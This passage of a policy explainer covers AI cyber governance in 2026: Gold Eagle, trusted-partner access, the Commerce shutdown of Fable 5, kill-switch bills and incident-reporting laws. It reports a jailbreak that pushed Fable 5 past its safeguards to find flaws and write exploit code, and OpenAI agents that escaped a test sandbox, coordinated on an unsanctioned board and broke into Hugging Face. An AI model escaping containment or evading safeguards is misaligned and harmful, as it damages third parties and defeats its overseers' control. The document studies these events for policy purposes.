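| Defenders fix 40 a day | 0, with five days to spare |
| Defenders fix 10 a day | 700 |
| The model finds 10 more flaws every day | 700 |
| A rival releases an equally good model on day 15 | 700 |
| Attackers get into a partner's account on day 10 | 800 |
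| Users take 20 days to install each fix | 800 |

Defenders can improve repair speed more easily than any other variable, and doubling it clears the list in 25 days. A longer head start also helps, but only if defenders fix flaws faster than the model finds them. If the model found 20 new flaws a day, the list would never get shorter.

A patch protects nobody until users install it. It can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what was wrong. This is one reason researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw.

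The developer doesn't control how soon rivals catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve Zero Energy, the UK's hardest cyber range. OpenAI released the model with safeguards, so defenders didn't immediately lose their advantage. But a government that had expected Anthropic's closest American competitor to take at least six months would have been wrong.

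Leaks become more likely as the number of partners grows. Suppose, using another invented figure, that each partner has an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker use its access during the head start. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. Anthropic required its new partners to meet security standards before they got the model, which should lower the risk for each one. A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights, because the provider can close the account once it notices the theft.

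Counting all open flaws equally makes a short head start look less useful than it is. If 100 of the 1,000 flaws are severe and defenders fix those first, they finish them in five days. Somebody has to work out which flaws matter most, and the US government has set up a clearinghouse partly to do that.

### What has the US vulnerability clearinghouse done?

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the help of other agencies and volunteers from industry. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and help prioritise and distribute the repairs. On July 14, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had begun to receive and prioritise reports.

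If ten companies scan the same open-source program with similar models, its maintainer might get ten reports of one flaw. Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse, is supposed to check such reports, remove the duplicates and pass the flaw to the maintainer once. It uses VINCE, a platform that CISA already used for reporting flaws, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A White House official told reporters that the work would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

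This could help with the shortage of maintainers' time. In the invented example, if duplicates and false alarms take up half the defenders' day, removing them would raise repairs from 20 to 40 a day and leave nothing unrepaired at release.

There is little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The launch announcement doesn't include a count of the flaws it had received or helped to fix, and the government doesn't appear to have published one since. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything.

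Companies have reasons to hesitate before joining Gold Eagle. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how companies could join, how it would protect their information or how it would set priorities. CISA later published guidance on reporting, but legal protection remained a concern. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might not report a flaw that has no fix yet without clearer protection. In early September, Wiley Rein was pointing clients to a 2015 law that shields companies sharing cyber threat information, but the law was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it.

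A central list of unfixed flaws would also be a very attractive target for attackers. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that federal financial regulators defended their cyber practices to Congress on December 1 after a breach of a Treasury system. Even if the breach did not involve Gold Eagle, it could worry a company deciding whether to send the Treasury details of its weaknesses.

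Small operators may have the most to gain. The executive order separately tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But a rural hospital with no security staff can do little with a list of 50 flaws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends giving operators of critical infrastructure technical support and replacing their oldest software. These measures would probably help such a hospital more than early access to a model.

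### Who should count as a trusted partner?

Early access under the executive order is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order has no test for who qualifies. Without one, a company that wants to become a trusted partner can't tell what it lacks or, if rejected, show that officials treated it unfairly.

Early access also has commercial value. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while most smaller competitors did not. There was a real security reason to include both companies, because they protect many customers, but that reason will nearly always favour companies that are already large.

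*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) also relays a warning from policy analysts that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that fall out of favour. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But the government's messages clearing partners remain secret, so a company that suspected such treatment would struggle to prove it.

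The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish "function-based criteria" for trusted partners. Such criteria would concern what an organisation does, and might include whether many people depend on its software, whether it can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model and its findings secure. A volunteer project whose code runs in millions of devices could then qualify without revenue or political contacts. A Dutch or Japanese maintainer could qualify on the same terms as an American one, unless the government added a nationality rule, which it would then have to defend in public.

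Developers already use similar criteria, but without clear thresholds. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, but it doesn't publish what is enough to qualify. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect is closer to a functional test. With a threshold of 100 million people, a rural hospital would not qualify, even though an attack on it could kill patients, so the criteria would need a separate route for small but essential services.

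Publishing the criteria wouldn't reveal the partners' names, so it would give attackers little help. Applying them would be harder. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing reached about 200 in its first two months. Officials and developers could approve whole categories at once, such as every licensed water utility that meets a security standard, and individually review only the applicants that fit no category.

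## Can a government withdraw a model after release?

A government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, although it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. It is much less clear whether Commerce had the legal authority to send the letter, or whether the danger justified it.

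### What happened in June 2026?

| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Trusted partners |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes export controls | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts some partners | None | Listed US organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | None yet | Listed US organisations |
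| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | The public | Listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to send either of two models abroad or transfer it to any "foreign person", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

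Commerce did not explain its security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The reason came out over the following weeks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

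Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

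Most of the published technical evidence supports Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, but even strong safeguards can have one serious flaw, and the researchers may have had much more time to test them after the shutdown than before it.

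### How can an export rule reach a hosted model?

Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical information from leaving a country. Fable 5's users never received its weights, so the Commerce Department needed a broader definition of "export".

Rozenshtein explains that under US rules, a company can export controlled technology by sharing it with a foreigner who is in the US, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a Canadian engineer in Texas reads controlled blueprints, that counts as an export to Canada. Commerce applied the same reasoning to the use of a model. It imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which binds one company immediately and needs no public rulemaking. Kessler said that such letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

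The ban on foreign users became a shutdown for everyone because it was based on nationality. The order covered foreign nationals in Chicago as well as in Shanghai, and a provider can usually estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and only about 90 minutes to comply. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

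The weakest part of the legal theory is the claim that using a model means receiving its technology. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreign persons everywhere.

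Commerce could reply that access does leak some technology, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of another model's answers (distillation). According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this probably wouldn't persuade a court, because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that an answer containing attack code might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning the whole model only if the filters don't work.

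No court ruled on the Commerce Department's legal theory, so the department could use it again. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

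### What did Anthropic agree to?

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It had already been working with officials on testing for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

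The government can also easily undo the settlement. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Spencer Fane is not neutral, because it had just sued the government over the order, but no published account contradicts it on this point.

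### Who bore the cost of the shutdown?

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The model had been on sale for only three days, so that is probably how many people could have used it, rather than how many did. Most of them lost little, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Businesses that had built a product around Fable 5, or planned to, lost more. Spencer Fane notes that eighteen days is longer than the brief outages providers usually compensate with credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel a contract. The firm advises customers to require proof that their suppliers can switch to another model.

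Allied countries got no special treatment. The June 12 letter applied to every destination, and the first exemption, two weeks later, covered a list of US organisations. Lutnick extended it to their foreign employees, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A French engineer at a US company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French power company could not. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still talking to the government about access for its international partners.

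The shutdown may have helped the government by showing companies that it can restrict their models. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary review path in Executive Order 14409. A senior official had therefore publicly linked the review to the threat of export controls.

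### What powers have lawmakers written for this purpose?

The European Union has a law that covers withdrawal, and two bills in the US Congress would create one. The table compares all three with the Commerce letter.

| | Commerce letter | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
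| Trigger | Risk of foreign military intelligence use | "Necessary and appropriate" | A listed type of incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None | None in the article | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| First review | None offered | Optional dialogue beforehand | Secretary answers a petition within 5 days | Secretary decides within 30 days of a request for a hearing |
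| Maximum civil fine | Not stated in the published accounts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The EU power took effect on August 2, 2026. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that refuses risks the fine in the table. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition of its own, so the Commission might have more freedom to use its harshest measure than a milder one. But a court could well read the two clauses together and require similar evidence for both.

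The Commission can also make a provider's promises legally binding and close the case. This resembles the deal between Commerce and Anthropic, except that the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision. According to its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the Commission prefers technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. It has not publicly used its power to withdraw a model, and it may lack the staff to use it well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 staff by 2030.

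It is uncertain how fast the EU could act in an emergency. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft rules would have let the Commission keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of a violation. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) objected that this went beyond the AI Act and gave providers no right to be heard. The final rules took effect on August 10, and the summary of them in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists no emergency measures.

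Members of Congress introduced both US bills in July. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order providers to use that ability after certain incidents, including when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A safeguard bypass is not a listed incident, so the bill would not have covered the Fable 5 case.

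The bill might not cover the incident that helped build support for it. Lawmakers used the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models to call for regulation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But the break-in happened during a safety test, and the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that an attack on another company's real systems was no longer part of the test, but it would be safer to write that into the bill.

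The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Risks involving weapons, including cyber weapons, count only if the model provides help that is "not otherwise publicly available". If Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything in the Amazon report, the Act would not have allowed Commerce to shut down Fable 5 because of that report.

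The FRONTIER Act would also ban other federal action to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a direct answer to the June letter, but Commerce based that letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence might get the models, not on catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could claim that the ban doesn't cover that justification.

### Are there narrower measures than a shutdown?

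A provider can reduce the risk from a hosted model without switching the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several ways to do this, and the FRONTIER Act would allow limits on particular users, purposes or means of access.

| Measure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one ability | A danger in one field, such as hacking | Blocks harmless requests too |
| Slow the model or cap its use | Attacks that need many attempts or long runs | One success may be enough |
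| Block a region | A legal or security problem in one place | Users can disguise their location |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that came with an update | The old version may have the same fault |

Slowing a model can give security teams more time to notice an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the UK's Zero Energy range. If the provider halved the model's speed, and that speed determined how long the attack took, the same attack would take about 31 hours. But the limit would also slow down hospital staff using the model or a company repairing its software with it.

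The Fable 5 case ended with a new filter for one kind of request, which is close to switching off one ability. Anthropic needed time to train that filter, so it wasn't ready on June 12. The company could perhaps have sent all requests to review code for flaws to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 that evening, which would have annoyed programmers without affecting other users. Returning completely to Opus 4.8 would also have been simple, and many customers probably did so. However, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws, so neither step would have removed the ability described in the Amazon report. Both would only have kept people from using Fable 5's greater skill for something worse.

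Regional limits would not have satisfied the Commerce Department, because its order applied to users based on their nationality, not their location. An EU order to withdraw a model from the European market would be easier to follow, since a provider can block most users in Europe without checking their nationality.

These measures work only if an official can order them. A licence requirement based on nationality left Anthropic to choose between an identity check it didn't have and a complete shutdown. Under a better law, the government would name the danger and let the provider propose the smallest change that removes it. The law would require a full shutdown only if no smaller change would work in time.

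### What does a fair emergency power need?

The case for withdrawing a model quickly is strong. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait 10 days before requesting a hearing, and the Secretary could take another 30 to decide. In those 40 days, a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra running continuously could finish about 62 attacks, each as long as its median run on Zero Energy. A government that had to win a hearing first would nearly always act too late. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act add that no law currently guarantees that a company can stop its own model. The case is weaker when the same ability is already sold elsewhere, since a fast shutdown then removes only one of many sources.

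The argument about abuse is also stronger than usual here because the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, and officials could have really feared the bypass. But a company can't easily tell a security decision from a punishment when it gets neither the evidence nor a hearing.

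Even so, many critics of the June letter want the government to have some power of this kind, and the disagreement is mostly about the conditions. Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power as long as it comes with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

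The first condition should be evidence that someone else can check. The June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the controls lifted. An official can answer all three questions in a few pages. Testing rival models is probably the best protection against favouritism, because it shows whether an order singles out one company for a problem its competitors' models share.

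Officials also need a way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The scale is sensible, but the companies writing it would benefit from low scores, so a government should do its own scoring.

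An emergency order should also expire automatically, so that officials have to come back with better evidence than they had when they issued it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a first order lasts no more than 45 days, and the Secretary must make a written finding before replacing it with a longer one. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date, which puts the burden on the company to get them lifted.

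The AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review better than the FRONTIER Act does. A company could petition a federal appeals court as soon as it received an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could review a first order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so under that bill the shutdown could have ended before any judge looked at the facts. Congress could combine the two bills by letting the government act at once and giving a judge the evidence, in secret if necessary, within about a week.

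## What must developers report, and how quickly?

Officials can't warn hospitals about a model, or get it withdrawn, until they learn that something has gone wrong. Since January 2026, California has required developers to report certain incidents within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with a deadline of 72 hours, and the EU's deadlines range from two to 15 days. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. If a thief copied the weights of a developer's best model, all three state laws would require the developer to report it only if the theft led to physical injury or enormous damage.

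### Who has to report, and to whom?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), although some duties begin a year later.

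All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so it can have duties long before it releases anything. It is a "large frontier developer" if it also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish documents, report incidents, and write confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

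In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help providers comply, gives the deadline in days. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that companies can comply with the Act in other ways. But most of the large American developers, including OpenAI, have signed it, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*.

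| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | "Serious incidents", including some cyberattacks |
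| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
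| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | Anonymised yearly report from 2029 | No publication of incident reports under the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ far more than the deadlines. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The states can fine only large developers for failing to report an incident, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

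### What do developers have to publish?

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and its reason for the change, within 30 days. Illinois doesn't require frameworks until 2028.

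The states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This gives the framework some force but also gives the developer a reason to promise little. California and Illinois ask how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording should make a vague framework somewhat harder to defend.

Developers must also publish a report by the time they deploy a new or substantially changed model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as this report. Under the state laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is testing, so a limited preview counts as deployment but internal use doesn't. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 on the day the preview began, the latest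 day that California allows.

Developers can remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from these documents. They must describe and justify each removal, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the full version for five years. The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In the EU, signatories of the Code must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

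### What counts as an incident?

The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

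A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

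These thresholds are very high. Only the fourth category doesn't require actual harm, so it is the only one likely to give the state a warning before a disaster. But the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk, and two honest companies could easily disagree about the same event.

The EU's categories are broader. A signatory of the Code must send a first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

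The five-day rule covers weight theft, even if nobody gets hurt. This is a big advantage over the state laws, because a government has the best chance of limiting the damage before the thief uses the weights. A death has a longer deadline than a hack, which is odd, but it may take longer to determine whether a chatbot contributed to a death than whether it broke into a server.

Even the EU rules leave a lot for the developer to decide. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code doesn't answer. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers include data on near misses when they report a related incident, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report.

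Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability isn't an incident under the state rules. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but the rules would probably not have required them to report this, because nothing had gone wrong yet. Ordinary misuse, such as a criminal writing scam emails with a public model, is well below the state thresholds, and outsiders learn about it mainly from providers' own reports.

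### Can a report reach a government before release?

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois have almost the same rule. These summaries are more likely than any other state-required report to give officials information about a model before outsiders can use it.

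Three months is a long time compared with some release intervals. Suppose that a developer sends a summary every 91 days and begins internal use of a new model at a random point in that cycle. If the release interval is 45 days, the chance that a summary falls due before release is

45 ÷ 91 ≈ 49%.

With a 90-day interval, the chance is 99%. A shorter interval therefore makes this tool much less reliable, even though the law hasn't changed. Claude Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before selected partners got access, so that whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

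A summary that arrives on time may still leave out the new model, because the rule covers "any assessment" and a developer that hasn't finished assessing the model has nothing to summarise about it. In California, a developer can also choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

It is also unclear which other agencies would receive a warning. New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 explicitly lets California share incident reports and reports from employees, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The law also limits access to staff who need to know. An emergency office could therefore receive a summary about a model with unusual hacking skills without the NSA or CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, learning about it.

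A better rule would require developers to send a short notice whenever they begin extensive internal use of a more capable model. The notice could contain the date, the results so far and the planned release date. The quarterly summaries could follow as usual. This would be a much smaller step than requiring approval or a waiting period before internal use.

Employees are another source of early information. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

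### Which rules covered the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw.

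| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two independent research firms publish technical reports |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack, and Forlini (2026) describes the August reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR also reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

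Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity separately, and the two companies then made contact, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The legal deadlines depend on when OpenAI's team noticed the activity, but OpenAI's July announcement didn't give that date. The next table therefore shows the deadlines for two possible dates, the last day of the attack and the day of OpenAI's announcement. It assumes that the event counted as an incident and includes the New York and Illinois rules for comparison.

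| Rule | Due if OpenAI knew on July 13 | Due if OpenAI learned on July 21 | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | July 28 | August 5 | Yes |
| EU Code, 5 days | July 18 | July 26 | Yes, but without enforcement until August 2 |
| New York, 72 hours | July 16 | July 24 | No |
| Illinois, 72 hours | July 16 | July 24 | No |

If OpenAI knew by July 13, it told the public a week before California's deadline but three days after the EU's. But a public announcement isn't a report to a regulator, and the company may have filed a confidential report earlier.

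California probably didn't require a report. The attack isn't known to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth could apply, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. Its exception for testing covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and probably not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so being in a test wouldn't by itself excuse the company from reporting.

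But California would also have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment isn't obviously deception. A cautious developer would have reported the break-in anyway, but the state might struggle to prove that OpenAI was required to report it.

The case that developers must report incidents during testing is stronger under EU law. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act applies the duty to report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Code defines use to include the developer's own use, and it counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. Serious incidents that the model causes during testing must therefore be reported too. The five-day rule explicitly mentions cyberattacks.

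OpenAI could still argue that the break-in wasn't "serious". The AI Act's definition takes priority over the Code and depends on outcomes such as serious harm to health or property. A break-in that both companies contained within days might not qualify. If it did, and OpenAI hadn't yet resolved it, the Code would have required an update within four weeks of the first report. That update would have been due in the second half of August at the latest, after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

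None of the four sets of rules requires a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, but a hospital with a small security team might not have. A duty to notify the victim would be simple to add and might do more good in the first few days than a report to a state agency.

### What has anyone filed or enforced so far?

Nobody outside government can tell how many reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce an anonymised summary until January 1, 2027. The summary may also be hard to anonymise. If only a few companies report and one report describes agents that broke into another AI company, readers could easily identify OpenAI even with its name removed.

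The best-known legal action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the company after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

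Nuisance and deception are older and broader legal claims than failure to report an incident. SB 53 allows these claims because its duties add to those in other laws. Prosecutors may also prefer them, since having to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. But even if the state wins on these claims, developers will still not know whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in is a critical safety incident.

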